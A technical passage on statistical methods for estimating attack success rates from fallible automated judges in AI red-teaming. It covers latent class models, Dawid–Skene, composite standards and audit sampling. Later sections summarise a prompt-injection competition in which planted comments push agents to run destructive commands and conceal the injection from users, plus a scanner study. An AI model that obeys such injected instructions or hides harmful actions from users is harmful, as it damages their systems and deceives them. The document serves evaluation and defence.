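Two judges can also suffice if they score two populations. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, assumed that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the disease is more common in one of them. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, so there are six frequencies for six unknowns (two prevalences and four error rates). In an AI evaluation, the populations could be two agents or two families of attack. A single judge is not enough, however many populations it scores, because each population adds one reported rate and one unknown true rate, while the judge's error rates remain unknown.

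Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data covered 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that the prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In another study, 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture took both tests, and the Mantoux test missed 3.0% of cases and the Tine test 3.3%.

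That is close agreement for a method that used no confirmed diagnoses, but the example was easy. The prevalences were so far apart that treating the Mantoux test as perfect gave nearly the same error rates for the Tine test. The 362 patients all had the disease, so their results could be used to check only the estimated miss rates, not the false alarm rates. Hui and Walter also considered conditional independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but that description does not fit two skin tests well.

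*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) groups items by classifier score and uses these groups as the populations, so the two populations need not be separate groups of people or systems.

### A worked example with three judges

Suppose that 20% of 10,000 attacks succeed, and that three judges have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95 each. If their errors are conditionally independent, the expected counts are:

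| Judges that flag the run | Runs | Successes among them | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 673 | 672 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 467 | 448 | 19 |
| 1 and 3 | 307 | 288 | 19 |
| 2 and 3 | 187 | 168 | 19 |
| 1 only | 553 | 192 | 361 |
| 2 only | 473 | 112 | 361 |
| 3 only | 433 | 72 | 361 |
| None | 6,907 | 48 | 6,859 |

The evaluator sees only the total number of runs with each pattern. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, show how to recover the true rate from averages of the verdicts:

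1. Judges 1, 2 and 3 flag 20%, 18% and 16% of the runs. These are their reported rates, p₁, p₂ and p₃.
2. Judges 1 and 2 both flag 11.4% of runs, so their covariance is 0.114 − 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.078. The covariance is 0.066 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.0572 for judges 2 and 3.
3. The third central moment is the average of (v₁ − p₁)(v₂ − p₂)(v₃ − p₃) over all runs, which is 0.02574. Under the model it equals α(1 − α)(1 − 2α)·J₁·J₂·J₃.
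4. Squaring the third moment and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every J and leaves (1 − 2α)²/[α(1 − α)]. Here the ratio is 2.25.
5. Since (1 − 2α)² = 1 − 4α(1 − α), a ratio of 2.25 means that α(1 − α) = 1/6.25 = 0.16. The solutions are α = 0.2 and α = 0.8.
6. Taking α = 0.2, the covariances give J₁² = 0.078 × 0.066/(0.0572 × 0.16) = 0.5625, so J₁ = 0.75. Then Se₁ = p₁ + (1 − α)·J₁ = 0.80 and Sp₁ = 1 − p₁ + α·J₁ = 0.95. The other judges' error rates follow in the same way.

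In a real test of 1,000 runs, sampling error would put a 95% margin of about ±4.1 points around the 20%, according to a large-sample calculation. Perfect labels for all 1,000 runs would give ±2.5 points, so the three judges' verdicts give about as much precision as 360 perfect labels. At a true rate of 5%, the same judges would give a margin of about ±2.4 points. In the earlier example, PPI++ reached that margin with 200 human labels and one weaker judge.

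All three judges must carry some information. If one has J = 0, its covariances with the others are zero, and the ratio in step 4 becomes 0/0.

The estimate of 2,000 successes includes 48 runs that no judge flagged. Their verdicts are identical to those of the 6,859 failures that no judge flagged, so their number is calculated by assuming that the judges miss successes independently. If the judges miss 20%, 30% and 40% of successes, all three miss 2.4% (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4). If all three judges always miss some kind of attack, the counts still fit the model, but the estimate leaves out those successes.

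### Why judges must do better than chance

In the solution α = 0.8, most attacks succeed and the judges flag failures more often than successes. Each judge flags 5% of the successes, and judges 1, 2 and 3 flag 80%, 70% and 60% of the failures. This solution produces the same eight counts. The model sorts the runs into two groups, but we cannot tell from the verdicts which group contains the successes.

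Jaffe and colleagues choose between the two solutions by assuming that more than half of the judges do better than chance. Hui and Walter suggest requiring J > 0 for the established test, arguing that a test without this property would have no practical value. The choice is usually easy for a well-defended agent, because one solution gives a low attack success rate and the other a very high one. It becomes risky when the judges are weak, because the evaluator can then be less sure that J is positive.

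### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

With more than three judges, there are more moment equations than unknowns, and in a finite sample the equations are slightly inconsistent. The usual approach is to find the values of α and the error rates that make the observed patterns most probable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for errors in patient records. Their model allows any number of categories and gives each judge a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each verdict for each true category. With two categories, the matrix holds only the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements, so the model is the one above. One of their datasets contains anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients on a four-point scale, and Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) analyse it again in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical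 Ratings*.

If the evaluator knew the outcomes, estimating the error rates would be a matter of counting. If the evaluator knew the error rates, Bayes' theorem would give the probability that each run succeeded. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at every outcome. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) uses the majority vote.
2. In the M-step, calculate α, the sensitivities and the specificities as if the current guesses were true. A run with a 70% probability of success counts as 0.7 of a success and 0.3 of a failure.
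3. In the E-step, use these values to recalculate the probability that each run succeeded. For a run that judges 1 and 2 flag and judge 3 does not, it is α·Se₁·Se₂·(1 − Se₃)/P(1,1,0).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

On the 10,000 runs above, the majority vote gives a success rate of 16.3% and a sensitivity of 0.89 for judge 1. That sensitivity is too high because the judge's own vote helped decide which runs counted as successes. The next two rounds raise the estimated rate to 16.8% and then 17.3%, and later rounds approach 20%. At the true values, a run flagged by judges 1 and 2 has a 96% chance of being a success, compared with 35% for a run flagged only by judge 1 and 0.7% for a run with no flags.

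EM may stop at a local maximum, where no small change improves the fit but a different set of values would fit better, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "a slow but sure way" to the maximum therefore overstates its reliability. Users can run it from many starting points and keep the best result, or start from a moment estimate like the one in the worked example. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) found that starting from a moment estimate works better than a random start. Neither remedy helps if the judges share errors, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple majority vote on one dataset where language-model judges were highly correlated.

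### Priors on the error rates

Pullin and colleagues note that EM often estimates a probability as exactly 0 or 1. If a security test has a dozen likely successes and a judge happens to flag them all, its sensitivity could appear perfect. A Bayesian version of the model avoids this by starting from a prior, a distribution that describes which error rates are plausible before anyone sees the verdicts. It gives a range of plausible values for α and every error rate.

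The priors in Pullin and colleagues' software work roughly as if each judge had already scored eight known successes and eight known failures and got about five of each right. The manual for the statistical language Stan, in *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, suggests a more optimistic prior, with an average accuracy of 83% for two categories. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) gives automated judges flat priors, under which every error rate is equally plausible, and gives human judges a prior that favours accuracy.

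The prior on the true rate needs more care in security testing, where that rate is the result the evaluator wants. Pullin and colleagues were mainly interested in the raters and the individual items, so they treat the rate as a nuisance parameter and use a default prior equivalent to six earlier cases, three of them positive. If one of 100 attacks succeeded, this prior would raise the estimate from 1% to about 4%, even if the evaluator knew the outcome of every attack.

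Priors can also supply outside information. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) describes Bayesian latent class analyses that use expert opinion or the results of earlier studies. With a strong enough prior, an evaluator can estimate the rate from only two judges. In the two-judge example, though, the evaluator could not tell from the verdicts alone whether the rate was 10.6%, 20% or 31.6%, so the estimate would depend on the prior.

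### Human review as one fallible verdict

The best argument for latent class models is that they don't have to treat anyone's verdict as the truth. When an evaluator measures a judge against human labels, any successful attack that the judge catches but the human reviewer misses counts as a false alarm. A latent class model can instead treat the reviewer as another judge with unknown sensitivity. If two other judges with few false alarms flag a run that the reviewer passed, the model can assign a high probability that the reviewer missed a successful attack.

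Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, used this approach to study tests for campylobacter, a common cause of bacterial gastroenteritis. Laboratories usually detect the bacteria by growing them in a culture, but they are fragile and may die before they can be cultured. The researchers ran five tests, including culture, on samples from 623 patients. The estimated prevalence was 9.0% using culture alone and 10.5% using the model, with a 95% interval from 8.4% to 13.3%. The model also estimated that culture detected only 82% of infections. Treating culture as the truth had made all the other tests look less accurate than they were. The model assuming conditional independence did not fit these data, and the researchers preferred one in which three chemically similar tests could share errors.

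A latent class model also estimates the judges' error rates on the runs under test, so the evaluator does not have to assume that a judge is as accurate on a new agent as it was on an old labelled set. Since the analysis only requires running the judges, a developer can repeat it for every new version of a model.

The model is fitted without a definition of success, so it estimates the rate of whatever yes-or-no property best explains the judges' agreement. If three judges all respond to a reply's harmful tone, the estimated rate is the share of replies with a harmful tone, whether or not those replies would help an attacker. Success may also be a matter of degree, as when a jailbroken model gives half of the instructions it was asked for. The class model is wrong for continuous quality, and *AGORA* (2026), which proposes another way to combine language-model judges, proves that Dawid–Skene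 then has an error that does not shrink as the number of items grows.

### Asking one judge many times

An evaluator with only one judge might run it several times on each attack and treat the verdicts as if they came from different judges. The verdicts can differ because language models' answers are usually somewhat random. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests a related approach, treating each combination of model and prompt as a separate rater. If repeated verdicts were conditionally independent, the number of flags per attack would follow a mixture of two binomial distributions, one for successful attacks and one for failed ones, and three verdicts per attack would be enough to recover α.

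Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested that assumption in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, giving 52,500 verdicts in total. Human labels served as the ground truth.

The models mostly repeated their own verdicts. On the 150 answers of which about half were correct, the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same answer, given the truth, was between 0.50 and 0.93. N verdicts with correlation ρ are as informative as N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81. Further repetition adds almost nothing, because the equivalent number of independent verdicts can never exceed 1/ρ.

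The binomial model treats this consistency as accuracy. If a judge flags some runs ten times out of ten and others never, the model estimates error rates close to zero, even if the judge is consistently wrong about many of those runs. Zhang and Martinez fitted the model in 42 settings, one for each combination of judge, prompt and set of questions. The model underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42, typically by 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers contained the rate measured from human labels.

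Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives each run its own probability of a flag. These probabilities vary around the judge's sensitivity for successes and its false alarm rate for failures. The parameter ρ describes how much they vary, and estimating it requires at least five verdicts per run. On the 150 balanced answers, the beta-binomial model's 95% intervals for the share of correct answers contained the human value in 90% of settings, compared with 62% for the binomial model.

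Much of the improvement comes from wider intervals. For the rate of accepting wrong answers, the beta-binomial intervals averaged 53 points wide, compared with 4 for the binomial model. In simulations where the true rate was 30%, the beta-binomial estimate was 1.6 points too low at a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 points too high at 0.75, and 8.2 points too high at 0.9. At 0.9, using a single verdict did equally well. Under the benchmark's own prompt, six of the seven judges had correlations above 0.7. If a judge always repeats its verdict, we learn only the reported rate p, which leaves one equation with three unknowns.

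The size of J mattered as much as the correlation:

| J of the judge | Settings | Average error in the estimated share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points |

In seven settings J was zero or negative, and the model ranked wrong answers as more likely to be correct than right ones. Zhang and Martinez therefore advise measuring J on a small labelled sample before relying on an unlabelled estimate. This is sensible, but it means the method is safest when the evaluator has some labels. They also caution that their correlations may not carry over to other tasks or to proprietary models.

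### Ranking systems with an unknown judge

Deciding which of two systems is more vulnerable takes less information than measuring how vulnerable either one is. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, explain this with geometry. Rewriting the equation for the reported rate as

p = (1 − Sp) + α·J

places every system on a line segment that runs from 1 − Sp, where every attack fails, to Se, where every attack succeeds. The true rate α is how far along the segment a system lies.

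Suppose a judge reports success rates of 5% for one agent and 8% for another. If the judge counts 0% of failed attacks and 50% of successful attacks as successes, the true rates are 10% and 16%. If it counts 4% of failed attacks and 100% of successful attacks as successes, the true rates are about 1% and 4%. The second agent is more vulnerable in both cases. A single judge with unknown error rates can therefore rank the two agents, provided that it does better than chance and has the same error rates on both. If its error rates differ between the agents, the ranking can be wrong, as in the earlier example of two equally vulnerable systems with reported rates of 46% and 60%.

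The result does not extend to scales with three or more levels. For example, a rubric might distinguish refusals, partly harmful replies and fully harmful ones. The shares of a system's replies that the judge puts at each level then define a point inside a triangle. Each corner is the point the judge would produce if all the replies had the same true level. Vossler and colleagues show that two different triangles can contain the same points but imply opposite rankings of the systems. The judge's labels may therefore not reveal which system is more vulnerable, even if the judge behaves identically on every system.

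They also built a Bayesian model in which the judge's error rates can differ between systems, and tested it on five benchmarks. On three of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini judged 19 models. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the Bayesian model's 95% intervals contained 89% of the true ranks, compared with 56% for intervals that account only for sampling error. Letting the error rates differ more widely barely changed the rankings on three of the five benchmarks. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77.

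## Combining several judges into one reference verdict

A latent class model depends on assumptions about how the judges' errors are related, and it gives each run a probability of success rather than a verdict. A composite reference standard gives each run a verdict by a rule fixed in advance, and the evaluator treats that verdict as the truth. Alonzo and Pepe (1998) proposed this approach in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* for cases where no perfect test exists, using chlamydia as their example. They argued that a composite is explicitly defined, is easy to interpret and does not depend on the results of the new test.

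*Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of the infection trichomoniasis. The researchers suspected that the usual culture test missed some cases, so they counted a patient as infected if either the culture or a microscope examination was positive. A rule can also give some tests more weight. A study of whether patients were taking a tuberculosis drug gave two points for a positive urine test and one point each for three weaker signs, such as the patient's own report, and required three points.

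Two teams that apply the same rule to the same verdicts will get the same rate, and neither has to fit a model or choose a prior. An any-positive rule also saves work, because a case needs no further tests after its first positive.

However, the choice of rule is subjective and can greatly change the result. Naaktgeboren and colleagues illustrate this with an example of 100 patients, based on the trichomoniasis study. Forty-four count as infected if one positive test is enough, and 26 if both tests must be positive. A new rapid test has an apparent sensitivity of 0.89 and specificity of 0.98 under the looser rule, and 0.96 and 0.80 under the stricter one.

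### The arithmetic of three rules

An any-positive composite misses a successful attack only if every judge misses it, and it leaves a failed attack unflagged only if every judge does. For K judges whose errors are conditionally independent,

Se(any) = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂)…(1 − Se_K) and Sp(any) = Sp₁·Sp₂·…·Sp_K.

An all-positive composite reverses this:

Se(all) = Se₁·Se₂·…·Se_K and Sp(all) = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)…(1 − Sp_K).

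A majority rule flags a run if more than half of the judges do. For three judges with the same error rates, and with f = 1 − Sp for the false alarm rate of each,

Se(majority) = Se²(3 − 2·Se) and 1 − Sp(majority) = f²(3 − 2f).

Suppose three independent judges each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. The last three columns give the attack success rate measured under each rule at three different true rates.

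| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | α = 0% | α = 2% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.600 | 0.950 | 5.0% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Any-positive | 0.936 | 0.857 | 14.3% | 15.8% | 30.1% |
| Majority | 0.648 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| All-positive | 0.216 | 0.9999 | 0.01% | 0.44% | 4.3% |

At a true rate of 2%, the any-positive rule catches nearly all the successful attacks but reports almost eight times the true number, because about 88% of its flags are false alarms. The all-positive rule has almost no false alarms but misses four in five successes. The majority rule gives the right rate only because its misses and false alarms happen to be almost equal in number. In 10,000 runs with 200 successes, it misses 70 successes and wrongly flags 71 failures. At a true rate of 20%, the misses far outnumber the false alarms, so it reports 13.5%.

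An evaluator can also treat the composite as a single detector and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to its reported rate. The majority rule is the most useful of the three here. At a true rate of 5%, it meets Lee and colleagues' condition for giving a better estimate than the human labels alone, while a single judge and the other two rules do not. This holds only if the judges' errors are independent or nearly so.

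### Why adding tests can make a composite worse

Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that under the any-positive rule each added test raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, unless every test has perfect specificity. The gain in sensitivity shrinks as fewer cases remain to be found, but false alarms keep accumulating. With the judges in the table, J rises from 0.55 for one judge to 0.79 for three, then falls to 0.76 for five and 0.60 for ten. When the true rate is 2%, the reported rate rises further above it with each added judge, from 6.1% with one to 11.2% with two and 24.1% with five.

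Shared misses reduce the benefit of extra judges. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that an any-positive rule is less sensitive when the tests tend to miss the same cases. Two judges that each catch 60% of successful attacks together catch 84% if their misses are independent, 72% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and only 60% if they always miss the same attacks. Shared false alarms, however, make the any-positive rule more specific than independent ones would.

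Dendukuri and colleagues object in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) that a composite ignores how uncertain each classification is. They cite a composite for tuberculosis in South African children that classifies a child as infected if a culture, a smear, a chest X-ray or a skin test is positive, so one positive result counts the same as four. In the earlier latent class example with three judges, a run flagged only by judge 1 had a 35% chance of being a success, while a run flagged by all three was almost certainly a success. A composite that requires only one flag would count both as successes.

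The results also depend on how common the disease is. In a hypothetical example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) assume that 20% of patients have typhoid. Their composite requires fever and a positive result from either a blood culture or a second laboratory test. The culture detects half of the cases and never gives a false positive, while the second test has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. The composite has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 88%, so it would put the prevalence at 24.4%. About two in five of the patients it counts as infected don't have typhoid.

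Storey and colleagues then measure a new test against this composite. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, but the measured values are 52.5% and 85.2%. The measured sensitivity is low because the composite labels some healthy patients as infected, so the new test's correct negative results for them are counted as missed infections. If the new test tends to make the same errors as the second laboratory test, with a correlation of 0.7, the measured values become 75.4% and 92.6%. These are much closer to the true values, but only because the shared errors offset the composite's own.

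If errors are independent, the same composite would put the new test's sensitivity at about 27% where 5% of patients have typhoid and about 75% where 70% do. Dendukuri and colleagues conclude that estimates based on composites may not be comparable between studies. Similarly, a judge checked against a composite could seem to miss a far larger share of attacks on a robust agent than on a weak one, even if its true sensitivity is the same on both.

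### When the judge under test helps to define the truth

Incorporation bias arises when the reference standard includes the test under evaluation. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this overstates the test's sensitivity and specificity. The bias can be hard to avoid when few tests exist. *Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis*, a study of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, used a composite reference standard that counted patients with negative microscopy as infected if at least two of the three tests under evaluation were positive.

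The size and direction of the bias depend on the rule. If an evaluator measures one of the three judges above against the majority verdict at a true rate of 2%, its sensitivity appears to be 74% rather than 60%, because its own vote counts towards the majority. Under an any-positive rule, the judge appears to have perfect specificity, because anything it flags counts as a success. But its apparent sensitivity drops to 38%, because the composite also counts the other judges' false alarms as successes that this judge missed.

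As Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note, leaving the judge under test out of the composite avoids incorporation bias, but the remaining judges still make errors. If the composite requires both remaining judges to flag a run, about a quarter of the runs it counts as successes are false alarms, and the judge under test appears to have a sensitivity of 46%.

### Settling only the disagreements

In discrepant analysis, researchers compare a new test with an imperfect reference, accept the result where the two agree, and use a further test, called a resolver, only where they disagree. This saves effort. In one study of narrowed heart arteries, readers re-examined each artery segment on which two imaging methods disagreed, then confirmed or revised their first reading. Naaktgeboren and colleagues point out that such a review can only increase the agreement between the two methods, so it can only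 overstate the new test's accuracy.

The same procedure would leave some successful attacks out of an AI evaluation. Suppose that two of the judges above score 10,000 runs, of which 200 are successes, and that a human reviewer who never makes a mistake settles every disagreement:

| Verdicts | Successes | Failures | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the run | 72 | 25 | All count as successes |
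| Only one flags it | 96 | 931 | The reviewer decides correctly |
| Neither flags it | 32 | 8,844 | All count as failures |

After 1,027 reviews, the evaluator reports a success rate of 1.9%. This is close to the true 2%, but the count includes 25 false alarms and leaves out 32 successes that both judges missed. Each judge appears to catch 75% of successes, although the true rate is 60%.

If the judges tend to miss the same attacks, with a correlation of 0.5, the number of successes that neither flags rises from 32 to 56, and the number on which they disagree falls from 96 to 48. The evaluator therefore sees fewer disagreements over real successes even though more successes escape both judges. Some modified versions of discrepant analysis also send the resolver a sample of the cases on which the judges agree, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues consider it an open question whether this removes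 enough of the bias.

### When a composite is sound

Naaktgeboren and colleagues accept that a composite reduces bias without eliminating it. They use the term only for designs in which every patient is meant to receive the same tests and be classified by the same rule, which excludes discrepant analysis. They recommend fixing the rule before the study and choosing tests that examine different biological aspects of the disease, so that one test can catch another's mistakes. They also recommend that whoever reads one test not know the results of the others if they could influence the reading. Finally, they ask researchers to publish the number of patients with each pattern of results, so that readers can apply a different rule and see how much the answer changes.

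An any-positive rule works best when its judges never raise false alarms. Three independent judges with a sensitivity of 0.6 and perfect specificity would report 1.87% for a true rate of 2%. Adding more such judges could only move the reported rate closer to the true rate, never above it. Even if the judges' misses were correlated, the reported rate would be a valid lower limit. Schiller and colleagues add that the composite is a reliable standard for measuring a new test only if its errors are also independent of that test's errors.

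A composite and a latent class model sometimes give similar answers. In *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis*, the composite classified 38.6% of 373 people as infected, and the latent class model put 35.6% in the corresponding class. The two methods' sensitivity estimates differed by at most five percentage points for each of the five tests. This agreement suggests that the choice of method made little difference here, but it doesn't rule out infections that all the tests missed.

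Storey and colleagues acknowledge the advantages of latent class models but prefer a composite for routine use because it is simple to calculate. They found that 21 typhoid studies used a composite, each a different one, and they want researchers in the field to agree on one. Dendukuri and colleagues reply that a shared rule cannot make results comparable when prevalence varies. They also argue that a clinician has to make a yes-or-no decision about treatment, but a researcher estimating accuracy does not. An evaluator who only needs the attack success rate doesn't need a yes-or-no verdict on each run either, but a developer deciding which runs to investigate does, and a composite is a reasonable tool for that.

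### Two verdicts in a prompt injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that used an all-positive rule for most of its 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In total, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including those of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 generations. A program, the tool judge, checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, for instance by comparing its tool calls with the attacker's target. A language model, the prompt judge, scored the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One was always concealment, which requires that the response not reveal the injection or the harmful action to the user. An attack passed the prompt judge if it scored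 above 7 on every criterion.

In 32 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if both judges passed it. Seven scenarios used only the tool judge, and two used only the prompt judge. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The rule resembles a medical composite, which combines imperfect tests for one condition, but its two judges test for different things. One checks whether the agent did the harmful thing, and the other checks whether the user would notice. Requiring both that the harm occurs and that the user would not notice it changes the definition of a successful attack. In one coding scenario, a planted comment contains an instruction to run a destructive command. If the agent runs the command but hints in its reply that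 the instruction came from a comment, it gets 4 to 6 points under the scoring guide, so the attack counts as a failure even though the damage is done.

Requiring an attack to pass both judges substantially lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the tool judge in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the prompt judge, which gives its reported rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of the attempts that passed the tool judge also passed the prompt judge, so its reported rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore looks about 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 by the competition's definition, but only about eight times as vulnerable if every harmful action counts. These calculations are approximate because some scenarios used a single judge. The tool judge's rate is more relevant to someone worried about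 deleted files, and the combined rate to someone worried about attacks that go unnoticed.

Even under the competition's own definition, requiring two verdicts makes misses more likely and false alarms less likely. If the tool judge caught 95% of the relevant successes and the prompt judge 80%, and their errors were independent, the pair would catch 76%. But the pair raises a false alarm only when both judges wrongly flag the same attempt, and this protection is valuable when so few attacks succeed.

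The participants also filtered the attempts, since they saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 of the 271,588 attempts, and the success rate counts all the others as failures. The $40,000 in prizes gave participants good reason to submit anything that looked like a success, but any success they failed to recognise never reached a judge.

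### Checking the verdicts of a vulnerability scanner

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between judges to decide which verdicts needed checking. They studied Garak, an open-source program that sends many kinds of attack to a language model and reports a success rate for each. Most of its built-in judges look for fixed words or patterns. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models, collected about 23,000 replies, and had Garak's judges and the language model Grok-4.1 each label them.

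In 22 of the 25 categories, the two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of replies, the threshold the researchers had chosen for calling a category unstable. In six categories, they differed on more than half. For those 22 categories, another language model, GPT-5.2, judged the replies without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's own judges matched GPT-5.2's verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time.

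Like discrepant analysis, the procedure uses disagreement to decide what gets a further check, but it selects whole categories rather than individual replies. In the 22 unstable categories, the verifier judged every reply, including those on which the first two judges agreed, so it could find successes that both had missed. Its labels also replaced theirs as the reference, so neither judge was tested against labels it had helped to set. This avoids the main faults of discrepant analysis in those categories.

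The accuracy figures measure agreement with the verifier, which is also fallible. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with the verifier on 93% of them. The verifier missed four successes and raised ten false alarms. If the verifier and Grok-4.1 tend to make the same mistakes, as two language models might, the 89% is too high and the comparison is unfair to Garak's simpler judges.

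Erez and colleagues also tried taking the majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4, whose individual accuracies were 89.3%, 85.3% and 82.0%. The vote was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent.

The verifier did not check the three stable categories, where the first two judges agreed on at least 95% of replies. If both judges miss the same kind of successful attack in these categories, Garak will report a success rate that is too low, and no step in the procedure will reveal the error.

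## Checking a random sample of the runs the judge passed

An evaluator who reads only the runs that a judge flags will find its false alarms but none of its misses. Discrepant analysis likewise can't find successful attacks that both judges missed. In a random audit, reviewers also read a random sample of the unflagged runs. If 1% of the sampled runs are successful attacks, then about 1% of all the unflagged runs are too, whatever made the judge miss them. This method doesn't require error rates from an earlier test or assumptions about how different judges' errors are related, but it does require new human labels for every test and assumes that those labels are correct.

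### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers often cannot apply the reference standard to everyone. A biopsy is invasive and expensive, so doctors mostly perform it on patients whose screening test was positive. Few people with a negative result have a biopsy, so the data contain few missed cases and few correct negatives. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* that using only biopsied patients therefore makes the test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low, an error called verification bias.

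The effect can be very large. In a study of diaphanography, a breast cancer test that shines light through the tissue, only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy. Among those 88, the test had a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.80. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) gives corrected values of 0.29 and 0.97. Its estimates imply that 37 of the 67 patients who tested positive had a biopsy, compared with only 51 of the 833 who tested negative. Seven of those 51 had cancer. If the same share of all 833 did, the test missed about 114 cancers rather than seven.

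This correction is the Begg–Greenes method, named after the two researchers who proposed it. It has four steps:

1. Divide the cases by test result.
2. In each group, calculate the share of the checked cases that have the disease.
3. Apply that share to the unchecked cases in the same group.
4. Calculate the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity from the completed table.

The third step assumes that checked and unchecked cases with the same test result are equally likely to have the disease. If T is the test result, D the true state and V = 1 means that someone checked the case, the assumption is

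P(D | T, V = 1) = P(D | T).

T can also include other recorded information, such as a patient's age or the result of a second test. The decision to check a case may then depend on anything in the record, but once the record is known, it must not also depend on the true state. Statisticians call data that meet this condition "missing at random".

When the assumption holds, the method works well. Arifin and Yusof simulated groups of 1,000 patients, 40% of whom had the disease, and a test with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. Doctors checked 80% of the patients who tested positive and 40% of those who tested negative. Estimates from the checked patients alone averaged 0.75 for sensitivity and 0.82 for specificity, while the Begg–Greenes estimates averaged 0.60 and 0.90.

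### An audit of 10,000 runs

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 runs. Reviewers read all 200 and confirm 150 successful attacks. They also read a random sample of 500 of the 9,800 unflagged runs and find 5 successful attacks.

| Judge's verdict | Runs | Runs reviewed | Successes found | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Unflagged | 9,800 | 500 | 5 | 98 |
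| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 155 | 248 |

Five successes in 500 runs is 1%, which gives an estimated 98 misses among the 9,800 runs the judge passed. The estimated true rate is therefore 248 in 10,000, or 2.48%, and the judge's sensitivity is 150/248, or about 0.60. An evaluator who had checked only the flagged runs would have reported 1.5%.

An evaluator who sampled the unflagged runs but forgot to scale up the number of missed successes would also be badly wrong. The judge caught 150 of the 155 successes among the 700 reviewed runs, so its sensitivity would appear to be 0.97.

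The estimate of 98 misses is imprecise because it rests on only five successes. A 95% interval for the share of successes among the unflagged runs is about 0.3% to 2.3%, or 32 to 227 misses. The true attack success rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.8% to 3.8%, and the judge's sensitivity anywhere from 0.40 to 0.82. The audit still rules out a true rate of 1.5%.

### When the audit finds no successes

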